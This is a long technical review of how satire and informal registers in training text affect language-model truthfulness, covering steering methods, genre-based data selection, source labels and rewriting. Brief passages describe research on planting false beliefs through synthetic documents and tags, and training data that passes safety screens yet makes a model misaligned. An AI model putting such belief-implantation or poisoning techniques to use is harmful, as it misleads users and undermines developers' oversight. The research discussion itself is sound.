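StyliTruth's explanation depends on style and truth directions overlapping in certain heads. Shen and colleagues measured the cosine between the two directions in each head. Its absolute value was larger in heads that both kinds of probe had selected, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). An earlier version of the paper, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, gave p = 0.0011 for what appears to be the same test, but only p = 0.01 fits the test statistic.

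The overlap may partly come from the pairs of true and false answers used to build the "truth" direction. The method assumes that the answers in each pair match in style and length, but TruthfulQA's answers often don't. The direction may therefore partly capture style, such as whether an answer starts with "no". It would then overlap with other style directions even if the model represents truthfulness separately from style.

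Removing the style directions from the truth differences also discards some information about truth. The exact share lost is

loss = Σ σ_j² ‖V_sᵀ v_j‖² / Σ σ_j²

where the v_j are the original truth directions and the σ_j are their singular values. Shen and colleagues estimate this as K/d and call it negligible. Their estimate assumes that the truth directions have no particular relation to the style directions. That may be reasonable for most heads, but the method applies the projection only in the heads where, by their own account, the two are related.

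With one direction of each kind (K = 1) and d = 128, the estimate is 1/128, or 0.8%. The actual loss is the square of the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.5, the loss is 0.5², or 25%, which is 32 times the estimate.

| Cosine between style and truth | Actual loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.8% |

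The estimate isn't negligible for StyliTruth's settings either. The method worked best with K = 64, and each head in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat produces 128 numbers, so K/d is 50%.

### Why it may still work

The method can still work after losing part of the truth signal, but the loss changes the explanation of how it works. The projection alters the truth push and leaves the style push unchanged. Suppose that style and truth have a cosine of −0.5 in some head. A style push of 4 units then moves the activation 2 units towards falsehood, whether or not the researchers have redefined the truth directions. An added truth push of about 2.3 units along the new direction, which is perpendicular to style, would cancel those 2 units without weakening the style.

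On this reading, StyliTruth compensates for the harm that the style push does instead of preventing it. One of the paper's checks can't be used to tell compensation from prevention. Stylised and ordinary answers look nearly the same along the new truth directions, but the method has just removed the main differences between them from those directions, so they were bound to look alike. A developer could stop the style push from affecting truth by removing the truth directions from the style vectors instead, though this would weaken the style.

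The better evidence for the projection comes from removing it. When Shen and colleagues added the style and truth pushes without separating them, the share of true answers in the *Red Chamber* style fell from 50% to 32%, and the style score fell too. Using one constant strength for every token instead of adjusting it lowered the share to 29%. (The printed figure is 0.2017, but the combined score beside it is consistent only with 0.2917.) Steering for style first and for truth in a second pass left 35% of the answers true and nearly erased the style, so it worked less well than steering for both at once.

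Separating style from truth in the shared heads can't explain all of StyliTruth's advantage over DRESS. When K was set to 128, the style subspace filled the whole space of a head, so the projection removed all of the truth signal from the shared heads. The model still gave true answers 42% of the time, compared with 31% for DRESS. That difference may come from steering toward truth in heads that StyliTruth doesn't use for style. DRESS steers only for style, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the benefit of separating style from truth.

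### What a test on satire would need

Steering a model towards Shakespearean English or the prose of an old novel may disturb it more than steering it towards a deadpan newspaper voice, because those styles are far from modern chatbot answers. Satirical headlines already look much like ordinary news, so steering towards them might do less damage and make any overlap with truth easier to see.

Building the right steering vector would be harder. To build it from paired texts, a developer would need neutral answers matched with accurate answers in a satirical voice, and satirical newspapers don't supply the latter. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) offers a way to control style without paired texts. But a vector built from real satirical articles could contain their false content as well as their voice if nothing held the claims constant.

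With accurate pairs, the developer could measure the cosine between the satire and truth directions in each head, then do the same for an equally distinctive but sober style, such as legal prose. The truth direction should come from plain statements with matched wording, half of them true and half false, to avoid TruthfulQA's bias towards denials. The developer could then steer towards each style with equal strength and count the errors on questions the model had answered correctly in a neutral voice. If satire led to more errors than legal prose and the answers were equally fluent, that would be good evidence that the satirical voice itself lowers accuracy.

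## Choosing pretraining text by genre

Steering acts on a model that has already learned how satirists and forum users write. Developers can also intervene much earlier, by choosing which genres go into the pretraining text and how much of each. A few researchers have done this explicitly, using register labels. Many others use quality filters, which favour some registers over others without labelling text by register.

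### Register labels and quality scores

Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, labelled a large collection of web text by register. Their classifier, a neural network trained on hand-labelled web pages, gives each register a certainty between 0 and 1 for every page. An English page receives every label with a certainty of at least 0.4, so it can have several labels or none.

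The scheme has nine main registers, divided into 25 classes. Of the English pages, 27% are informational description, 18% narrative (mostly news and blogs), 6.5% discussion and 5.4% opinion. Almost a quarter have more than one label. The classifier's F1 score averages 77% on the five languages it was trained on, so a set of "forum" pages chosen with it will include some other text and miss some forums. None of the main registers is satire, so an Onion article would probably be labeled narrative, like real news.

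A register label identifies a page's genre, not whether the page is worth training on. A quality filter assesses this by scoring each page and discarding those below a cut-off. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates choosing which documents to keep from choosing how much text to sample from each domain. Register labels are most useful for choosing how much to sample.

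### Models trained on one register each

Myntti and colleagues used these labels to pretrain a series of models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens apiece. Twelve of the models each learned from a single class of text. Another learned from a random sample of the whole collection, with its natural mix of registers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on nine multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 31%.

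| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pages labelled both how-to and informational | 46.5 |
| Natural mix of all registers | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of a person or thing | 45.2 |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7 |
| How-to instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1 |
| Informational description (wikis, information sites) | 43.7 |
| Discussion forums | 43.1 |
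| Spoken (interviews, speeches) | 42.2 |
| News only | 41.8 |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3 |
| Machine translation | 37.4 |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

The natural mix beat each register used alone. The only class that did better was pages with two labels, which also beat how-to pages and informational pages taken separately. Opinion text did surprisingly well, while news did worse than forum discussion. Each row comes from one training run, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

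Myntti and colleagues then combined the more successful classes in equal shares, starting with three (the two-label pages, how-to instructions and descriptions) and adding one more at a time.

| Combination | Average score |
|---|---|
| Three starting classes | 46.6 |
| Plus opinion | 47.5 |
| Plus narrative | 47.2 |
| Plus discussion forums | 46.4 |
| Plus spoken | 46.5 |

The model trained on the best combination outscored those trained on the natural mix and on FineWeb, a carefully cleaned web collection (46.6). Adding opinion text raised the score even though it displaced some of the other text. Adding forum text lowered it, though not necessarily because forum text is harmful. The total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so adding forums cut each of the other five classes from a fifth of the training text to a sixth.

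The averages hide large differences between tests. The model trained on how-to text was among the best at completing sentences and reasoning about physical objects, but among the worst on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Narrative text helped with questions about social situations but hardly helped with the harder science questions. The model trained on opinion text did well on social situations and everyday knowledge. The ranking of genres therefore depends on which skills a developer cares about.

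None of the nine tests measures truthfulness, so the results can't show that forum text lowers a model's standards for what it asserts. Like multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the tests didn't require a model to write in the voice of its training text. The models averaged just under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so there was little room for a change of voice to lower their scores on that test.

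The ranking doesn't match how much evidence each genre normally requires either. Reporters need support for claims that reviewers or preachers can make without it, yet opinion text scored almost three points higher than news. To test for register contamination, researchers could train one larger model on forum text and another on descriptions, fine-tune both on the same neutral answers, and question each in a forum voice and a plain one.

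### What quality filters favour

FineWeb-Edu is a widely used collection of the more educational pages in FineWeb. To make it, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) used Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, applied it to 15 trillion tokens of text, and kept the pages whose scores rounded to 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

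A model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. Selecting for educational value also changed the mix of registers, so the first model was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic writing, while the second was better at predicting posts from Reddit and 4chan.

The rating instructions reward coherent writing, resemblance to textbooks and relevance to school subjects. None of the five points depends on whether the page's claims are true. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much the score depends on style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, without adding or removing facts, and scoring both versions.

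Rewriting the pages raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas examined. About 6% or 7% of pages (the paper gives both figures) went from failing the FineWeb-Edu filter to passing it. In one example, a tea drinker's chatty review scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which begins by reporting that "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76 and would pass, although the evidence for its claims was still one person's opinion of one pot of tea.

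Some of this increase is reasonable, because the rewriting also made untidy pages more coherent, and coherence earns points under the rating instructions. But the original ratings are also part of the problem. On 100 pages, human raters following the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

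*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes another popular filter, usually called DCLM, which defines quality by example. Half of the examples are random web pages, labeled low quality. The other half, labeled high quality, come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The filter keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble the high-quality examples.

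Selecting pages this way worked better than using Wikipedia as the model of good writing. On a group of 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, a model trained on the filtered pages scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 for the Wikipedia version. The result suggests that forum text can be useful in training models, although the tests measure ability and the Reddit posts only guided the selection. Readers also vote for explanations they like, which may not be correct.

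The DCLM filter also favors some genres over others. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the filter's positive examples are mostly questions, instructions and answers, with little encyclopedic or book-style prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that this kind of classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality and found many of them well written and informative. The classifier may have learned to reject news articles because they don't look like answers to questions. A developer who combined this filter with one for encyclopedic prose would be combining two preferences about voice without directly measuring accuracy.

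### Sorting pages by topic and format

WebOrganizer, introduced in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), makes such preferences visible by sorting web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The formats include tutorials, academic writing, question-and-answer forums and comment sections. Format covers a page's style, purpose and venue, so it is close to register. A large Llama model labelled sample pages, and small classifiers learned to imitate its labelling. Topic and format were almost independent, so a developer can adjust one without changing the other much.

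Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both increased the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums, but DCLM kept far more comment sections and creative writing. They also trained 512 tiny models on different mixes of text to predict which mix would do best on MMLU and on a sentence-completion test. The mix predicted to do best on MMLU contained more question-and-answer forums. Myntti and colleagues may therefore have found a poor result for forums partly because their forum category was too broad.

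They then trained billion-parameter models on the new mixes. Across nine tests, changing the proportions of formats raised the average score from 51.6% to 53.4%, and also changing the proportions of topics raised it to 54.6%. The FineWeb-Edu filter alone reached 54.2%, and combining it with the new proportions gave 56.2%. As in the register study, none of the tests measured truthfulness.

Another experiment measured how much of each filter's benefit came from its mix of topics and formats alone. Wettig and colleagues copied the proportions that each filter produced but picked pages at random within each category. This recovered 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu but only 35% of the gain from DCLM. Most of DCLM's benefit came from choosing better pages within a category, which isn't possible using the labels alone. Wettig and colleagues mention factual errors as one thing their categories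 don't capture.

Later projects have extended this kind of labelling. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, labels 24 trillion tokens of web text by topic, format, complexity and quality. Compared with the best existing collections from the web, a medical collection made with simple filters on these labels gave results 8.6% better, and a mathematics collection made the same way gave results 8% worse. *propella-1* (2026) also labels documents for several properties at once. With separate labels, a developer could in principle keep informal pages while removing inaccurate ones.

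### Removing a genre or removing its errors

Whether pretraining text is chosen by genre or by page matters for register contamination. If a model infers a speaker's reliability from the voice, contamination depends on the accuracy of the text in that voice rather than the amount.

If 70% of 1,000 forum posts are accurate and a developer discards 900 at random, about 70% of the remaining posts will still be accurate, so the forum voice will be as strong a sign of unreliability as before. Discarding the inaccurate posts instead would weaken that association, and the model would still learn how people talk on forums.

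Satire is different because it shares a voice with real news. Suppose that a collection contains 900 news reports that are right 95% of the time and 100 satirical articles, in the same deadpan style, that are right 30% of the time. The accuracy of text in that style is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

Removing the satire raises it to 95%. Sober news reports would benefit too, since their style would no longer suggest a joke. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the model can tell satire from news only by style. If it recognises the absurdity or the newspaper's name, removing the satire helps much less.

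A developer would also have trouble finding all the satire. Blocking The Onion's website would miss copies elsewhere, such as ResFrac's repost of the article about eating rocks. Screening for harmful content is not enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, mostly through fiction and role-play.

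### Keeping some 4chan text

Removing a genre may also make its influence harder to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the 4chan board that GPT-4chan learned from. The 4chan posts never made up more than a quarter of the pretraining text.

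The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic by steering 30 of their attention heads. They gave each model prompts from two test sets and used an automatic service to score the toxicity of its replies from 0 to 100. The last column shows the model's average error when predicting ordinary web text, so an increase means the model lost some general ability.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
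|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on Toxigen than the clean model under medium steering and about as toxic on the other test, and it lost less general ability. The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text. Above that, toxicity after steering began to rise again but stayed below the clean model's.

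Other methods gave a similar pattern. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, the clean model scored 38.9 on Toxigen and the 10% model scored 27.5. The gap was much smaller after fine-tuning on examples of good answers (39.3 against 37.6).

Li and colleagues' explanation is that directions in the model's internal state overlap, a problem StyliTruth also tries to solve for style and truth. A model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction shared with unrelated features, so pushing it away from toxicity would damage those too. They define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. In a small toy model with more features than dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as they added examples of it.

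The evidence from Olmo is less direct. Probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately in the model trained with 4chan text, but the experiment did not measure the overlap itself. The models with 4chan text had also trained on more text in total, and no control model trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text. The experiment measured toxicity, so it provides no evidence about whether 4chan posts make a model more likely to state falsehoods.

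If the same holds for satire, a model pretrained on a moderate amount of it might represent satire and truth more separately, and a developer could strengthen or weaken the satirical voice with fewer factual errors. Nobody seems to have tested this, which would require pretraining several models with different amounts of satire and measuring how much the representations of satire and truth overlap in each.

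### Recognising satire

A model that has never seen satire may not recognise it. The nearest evidence again comes from toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing toxic pages from the pretraining text made a model worse at identifying toxicity, and so did applying a general quality filter. Removing toxic pages also made the model produce less toxic text, but the quality filter unexpectedly made it produce more.

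By analogy, removing satire from the training text should make a model less likely to repeat jokes it learned there. But a chatbot with search access will still come across satirical articles, and if it was trained without satire, it might treat them as news. It would probably also be worse at writing satire on request. The developer of a medical assistant that answers only from approved documents might accept both drawbacks. For a general search assistant, though, failing to recognise a joke could be worse than repeating one from training.

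The amount of satire a model needs is unknown, and the 10% figure for 4chan is a poor guide. Abusive posts can often be identified by the words they contain, but recognising deadpan satire takes enough knowledge of the world to notice that its claims are absurd. A small model may lack that knowledge, in which case more satire could teach it more false news.

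## Labelling sources and rewriting text to keep tone apart from claims

A developer can keep satire and forum threads in the training text and still change what a model learns from them. The developer can label each text with its source, rewrite the text, or add examples that break the link between a voice and its usual accuracy. Another option is to leave the training alone and add the voice only after the model has answered.

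### Putting the web address in front of the text

Under the source-mixture formula, a web address at the top of a page identifies the source, so a model has less need to infer it from the voice.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, using a method they call MeCo. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. A model that saw addresses throughout pretraining averaged 50.3% on ten tests when given no address, compared with 55.7% for an ordinarily trained model.

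The 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model averaged 56.7% across ten tests, and an ordinary model needed 50% more text to match it. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. But ordinary training reached 37.8% with either more text or more strictly filtered text, so the gain may have little to do with labelling the source. The gain is also only about 27 questions, based on one training run of each model.

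Gao and colleagues also put different addresses in front of the test questions, which is more informative about register contamination. The table shows the percentage of questions the same MeCo model answered correctly.

| Address before the question | Easier science | Harder science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
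| www.factmonster.com (a trivia site) | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Only the address changed, so neither general damage nor newly learned falsehoods can explain the differences. The 4chan address lowered every score, as a shift in standards would, but any one of the drops is small enough to be due to chance. None of the four tests measures truthfulness, and the questions were all in plain prose, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trusted address would keep a model accurate while it writes like 4chan.

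The addresses worked just as well when Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string. The model evidently benefits from learning which documents belong together, even if the labels don't show which sites are reliable. But a label is less informative when it covers different kinds of documents. "Reddit.com" covers both AskHistorians and amateur guesses about medical symptoms, and ResFrac's copy of the article about eating rocks would carry the address of a consulting firm.

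Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source of unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial text from formal grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. If this holds for real text, a brief request for a satirical voice might affect such a model less, but the model might also fail to recognise a headline on its own as a joke.

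### Learning which sources to trust

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how labels affect the number of facts a model can store. They trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people whose facts each appeared 100 times during training. The rest was "junk" biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them.

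In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, junk training data cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. The loss shrank to a factor of two when they put the same marker, which they compare to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, before every useful biography. The models had to learn from the text alone that the marker signalled something worth learning.

This experiment tested recall, not truthfulness, because the junk was rare rather than false. Satire may be similarly rare, since a satirical newspaper usually prints each joke once. Labels might then help a model use less of its capacity on jokes, but the result doesn't show that the model would stop treating the jokes it did learn as true.

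Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing belief. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on text in which random names stood for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings used as tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the text, such as an answer saying that xyz was a queen, while definitions with the other tag always conflicted with them.

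The researchers then fine-tuned the model on definitions of new names, without any questions. It later answered questions about these names better when the definitions had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned to absorb more from one source than from another, although the effect was small and the data were artificial.

The experiment tested which statements a model comes to treat as true, but two results complicate its findings. On direct questions about whom a name stood for, definitions with a tag the model had never seen worked better than definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this. When they made the reliable tag right only 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false definitions with that tag more than the correct definitions with the unreliable tag. A model that learns to treat a newspaper's address as a sign of reliability may likewise absorb that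 newspaper's mistakes more readily.

### Labels that call a text false

A developer could go further and state at the top of each satirical article that its claims are false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested such warnings by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of generated documents that presented a falsehood as fact, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. A warning that the document was synthetic and meant to mislead weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity. The warning had little or no effect on belief in more plausible falsehoods, even when it listed the false parts. When asked directly, the model still identified the documents as untrustworthy.

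Slocum and colleagues also varied the people and institutions named in the documents. Well-known names, invented names and no names led to about the same level of belief. This counts against the idea that models automatically discount claims from doubtful sources.

The researchers got better results by rewriting the training text as chats and telling the model at the start of each one that the facts were false but it must pretend they were true. Once they removed this instruction, the model did not treat the claims as true. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document.

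In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of mostly false claims, labelling each document with a tag at the start that stated its claim. When they later put a new false claim in the tag, the model acted on it without mentioning the tag in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. The fine-tuned model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, whereas models trained on a single falsehood without a tag lost that ability.

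By analogy, a developer might start each satirical article with a one-line summary of its joke, so that the model learns to make the article's claim only when the summary is there. But Sutradhar and Roger wanted their model to believe what was in the tag, so their method also lets anyone who controls the tag feed the model falsehoods. They also mixed in ordinary answers from the original model, which may be much of the reason their model stayed sound.

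### Rewriting web text

Rewriting changes the voice of the training text itself. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues used Mistral 7B to paraphrase web pages in several styles, including "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia" and a question-and-answer format. They then pretrained models with about 1.3 billion parameters on the rewrites, usually mixed with equal amounts of the original text. These models learned about three times as fast as models trained on raw text alone.

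Their tests included TruthfulQA. The middle column gives the amount of original web text behind each training set.

| Training text | Original text (billion tokens) | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 170 | 33.5 |
| Raw web text | 85 | 34.1 |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | 85 | 44.0 |
| Question-and-answer rewrites plus raw text | 85 | 40.6 |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | 35 | 43.0 |
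| Wikipedia-style rewrites | 35 | 36.3 |

Maini and colleagues suggest that Mistral may have corrected misconceptions as it paraphrased. If so, the Wikipedia-style rewrites should have helped about as much as the question-and-answer rewrites, since Mistral wrote both. But models trained on the Wikipedia-style rewrites scored only slightly higher than models trained on raw text. Most of the gain seems to come from the question-and-answer format, which resembles the test. An encyclopedic voice in the training text appears to do little for truthfulness by itself.

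Rewriting 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 hours of processor time, more than training one of these small models. However, a developer only has to rewrite the text once and can then reuse it.

Later methods try to rewrite more faithfully. ReWire prompts a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to reason about each page before rewriting it, while ProX makes limited edits such as deletions. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train rewriters with 1 or 4 billion parameters, rewarding them for better quality, similar meaning and length, and the same structure. RePro preserved 95% of the key points in the original pages and left out far fewer than ReWire or the Wikipedia-style method.

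Models pretrained on both original pages and RePro's rewrites scored 4% to 15% higher, in relative terms, on 22 tests than models trained on original pages alone. The tests covered skills such as reasoning and world knowledge, but truthfulness was not among the reported categories. None of the four rewards depends on whether a page is true, either.

### Why a sober rewrite doesn't fix satire

Faithful rewriting is useful when a page makes accurate claims in an unsuitable voice, such as a correct forum answer full of insults. Satire like The Onion's has the opposite problem because it makes absurd claims in the voice of a respectable newspaper. A faithful Wikipedia-style version of The Onion's article would state that geologists advise people to eat at least one small rock a day. Google's AI Overviews produced much the same statement.

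Rewriting might even do harm, because a paraphrase that removes an article's absurd details also removes the signs that it is a joke and leaves a more plausible falsehood. Slocum and colleagues found that plausible falsehoods took hold more firmly than blatant ones.

Editing the joke out of a satirical headline can also remove a claim. In an online game, players edited headlines from The Onion to make them sound like real news while changing as little as possible. Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting Serious about Humor*, gave the same task to language models. In their example, "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species" becomes serious once an editor deletes "Delicious". The other words were already ordinary news prose, and the deleted word supplied both the joke and a claim about how the species tastes.

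For each kind of headline, students judged whether 100 examples were real news or satire.

| Headlines | Judged real | Average words edited |
|---|---|---|
| The Onion, unedited | 4% | none |
| Edited by players | 33% | 2.9 |
| Edited by GPT-4 | 49% | 3.8 |
| Edited by GPT-3.5 | 51% | 4.5 |
| Actual news | 81% | none |

The students judged whether the edited headlines were plausible, and nobody had to check whether they described real events. If the original names a real senator, the serious version may be a believable false report about that senator, which is worse training text than the joke. To turn satire into fact, a rewriter would have to find out what is true and write a new article.

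The edited headlines are more useful for training a classifier to recognise satire. A classifier built on Mistral 7B correctly sorted 80% of new headlines from the game after training on The Onion's headlines and the players' serious versions, but only 66% when the serious examples were unrelated news headlines. A developer could use such a classifier to label satire that has lost its web address, though even the better version mislabelled one headline in five on this deliberately difficult test.

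### Breaking the link between voice and accuracy

A developer could weaken the link between a comic voice and falsehood by training a model on true answers in that voice and on false claims, clearly marked as false, in a formal one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, which used random strings as tags, offers some support for this. When they made each tag accurate exactly half the time, the model no longer absorbed more from text with one tag than from text with the other. A voice is harder to isolate than a random string, but the same principle may apply.

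Slocum and colleagues found that a warning at the top of a document often fails, so a safer way to include formal falsehoods is to put each one in a user's message, in the style of a textbook, and have the assistant correct it. The developer would then train the model only on the assistant's reply, so that it isn't trained to produce the false claim. The training set should also include true formal claims, or the model might learn to reject anything that sounds official. Sutradhar and Roger added true claims to their training set for a similar reason.

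The source of the true answers also matters. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that a model's own answers can work better than an encyclopedia. The researchers had three models write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, and split the answers into single claims. They used a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether each claim was true. They then removed the claims predicted to be false, joined up the rest and fine-tuned the model on the result. The table shows how Mistral 7B did on biographies of people not in the training set.

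| Fine-tuning text | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 63 | 1% |
| Wikipedia | 55% | 10 | 27% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 67% | 11 | 32% |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 70% | 11 | 28% |
| Own answers, filtered by the probe | 77% | 11 | 29% |

Much of the improvement over the original model may come from giving shorter answers. But the fine-tuned versions gave answers of about the same length as each other, so length can't explain why training on the model's own filtered answers beat training on Wikipedia by 22 points. For Llama 2, training on correct plot summaries from Wikipedia even lowered the share of correct claims from 47% to 26%.

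A likely reason is that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to state things it doesn't know. If a developer rewrote encyclopedia entries as jokes, the model could therefore learn to assert things without knowing them when it uses a comic voice, even if every claim in the entries were true. It would be better to collect the model's own plain answers, filter them and then make them funny, and to include funny ways of saying "I don't know". The experiment used only plain prose, so the extension to comic voices is untested.

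### Answering first and adding the voice afterwards

The same sequence can work without any training. When a user asks for a funny answer, the system first has the model answer plainly. It then has the model rewrite that answer in the requested voice, keeping every claim, and compares the two versions. Like StyliTruth, this aims to keep tone apart from claims, but it doesn't edit the model's internal state. Unlike adaptive-tone training, it doesn't require the model to turn serious whenever facts matter.

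For example, the plain answer to a question about kidney beans might be: "Boil soaked kidney beans hard for at least 10 minutes. Undercooked beans are poisonous, and a slow cooker may not get hot enough."

A first comic version might read: "Soaked kidney beans remain poisonous, officials confirmed Tuesday, but will stand down after 10 minutes at a hard boil. A slow cooker at the scene declined to comment." This omits the words "at least" and the warning about slow cookers. After the check, a second version might restore both and keep the joke by ending: "...will stand down only after at least 10 minutes at a hard boil, a temperature that a slow cooker at the scene admits it may never reach."

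The check can use the same tools as *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, which split answers into claims with one language model and used another, MiniCheck, to judge whether a reference text supports each claim. Here the check has to run in both directions, confirming that every claim in the plain answer appears in the comic one, so that no warning is lost, and that the comic answer adds no new advice.

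The second direction is harder, because a checker that takes every statement literally would also reject "officials confirmed Tuesday". The checker has to allow additions that no reader would act on, such as a slow cooker that declines to comment, but reject an invented cooking time. This is difficult with deadpan satire, because its false claims are meant to sound real. In practice, the jokes would have to stay in the framing and not change the facts.

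RePro's results give a rough idea of why the check is needed. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of surviving the rewrite, all three claims about the beans would survive only 86% of the time. The 95% figure comes from rewriting web pages, and a comic rewrite might preserve more or fewer claims.

The extra steps add expense and delay. Suppose that each version of an answer takes 150 tokens and the check takes 100. The system then writes 400 tokens instead of 150. If one answer in ten needs another rewrite and check, the average rises to 425 tokens, or 2.8 times the original number, not counting the extra text the models must read. The user must also wait for the check to finish. A system could save money by skipping these steps for requests that contain no factual question.

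The method also cannot correct a plain answer that was already wrong. If 5% of plain answers are wrong, rewriting changes a claim in 14% of the rest, and the check catches 90% of those changes, about 6.3% of the final answers will contain an error.

These numbers are invented, and the method is a proposal that still needs testing. A developer could test it by asking the same questions plainly, with a direct request for the comic voice, and with the answer-first method. If the method works, the developer could also fine-tune a model on the checked comic answers, so that most of the extra work would happen once, in training, instead of in every conversation. The plain versions of those answers would provide the same-data control.
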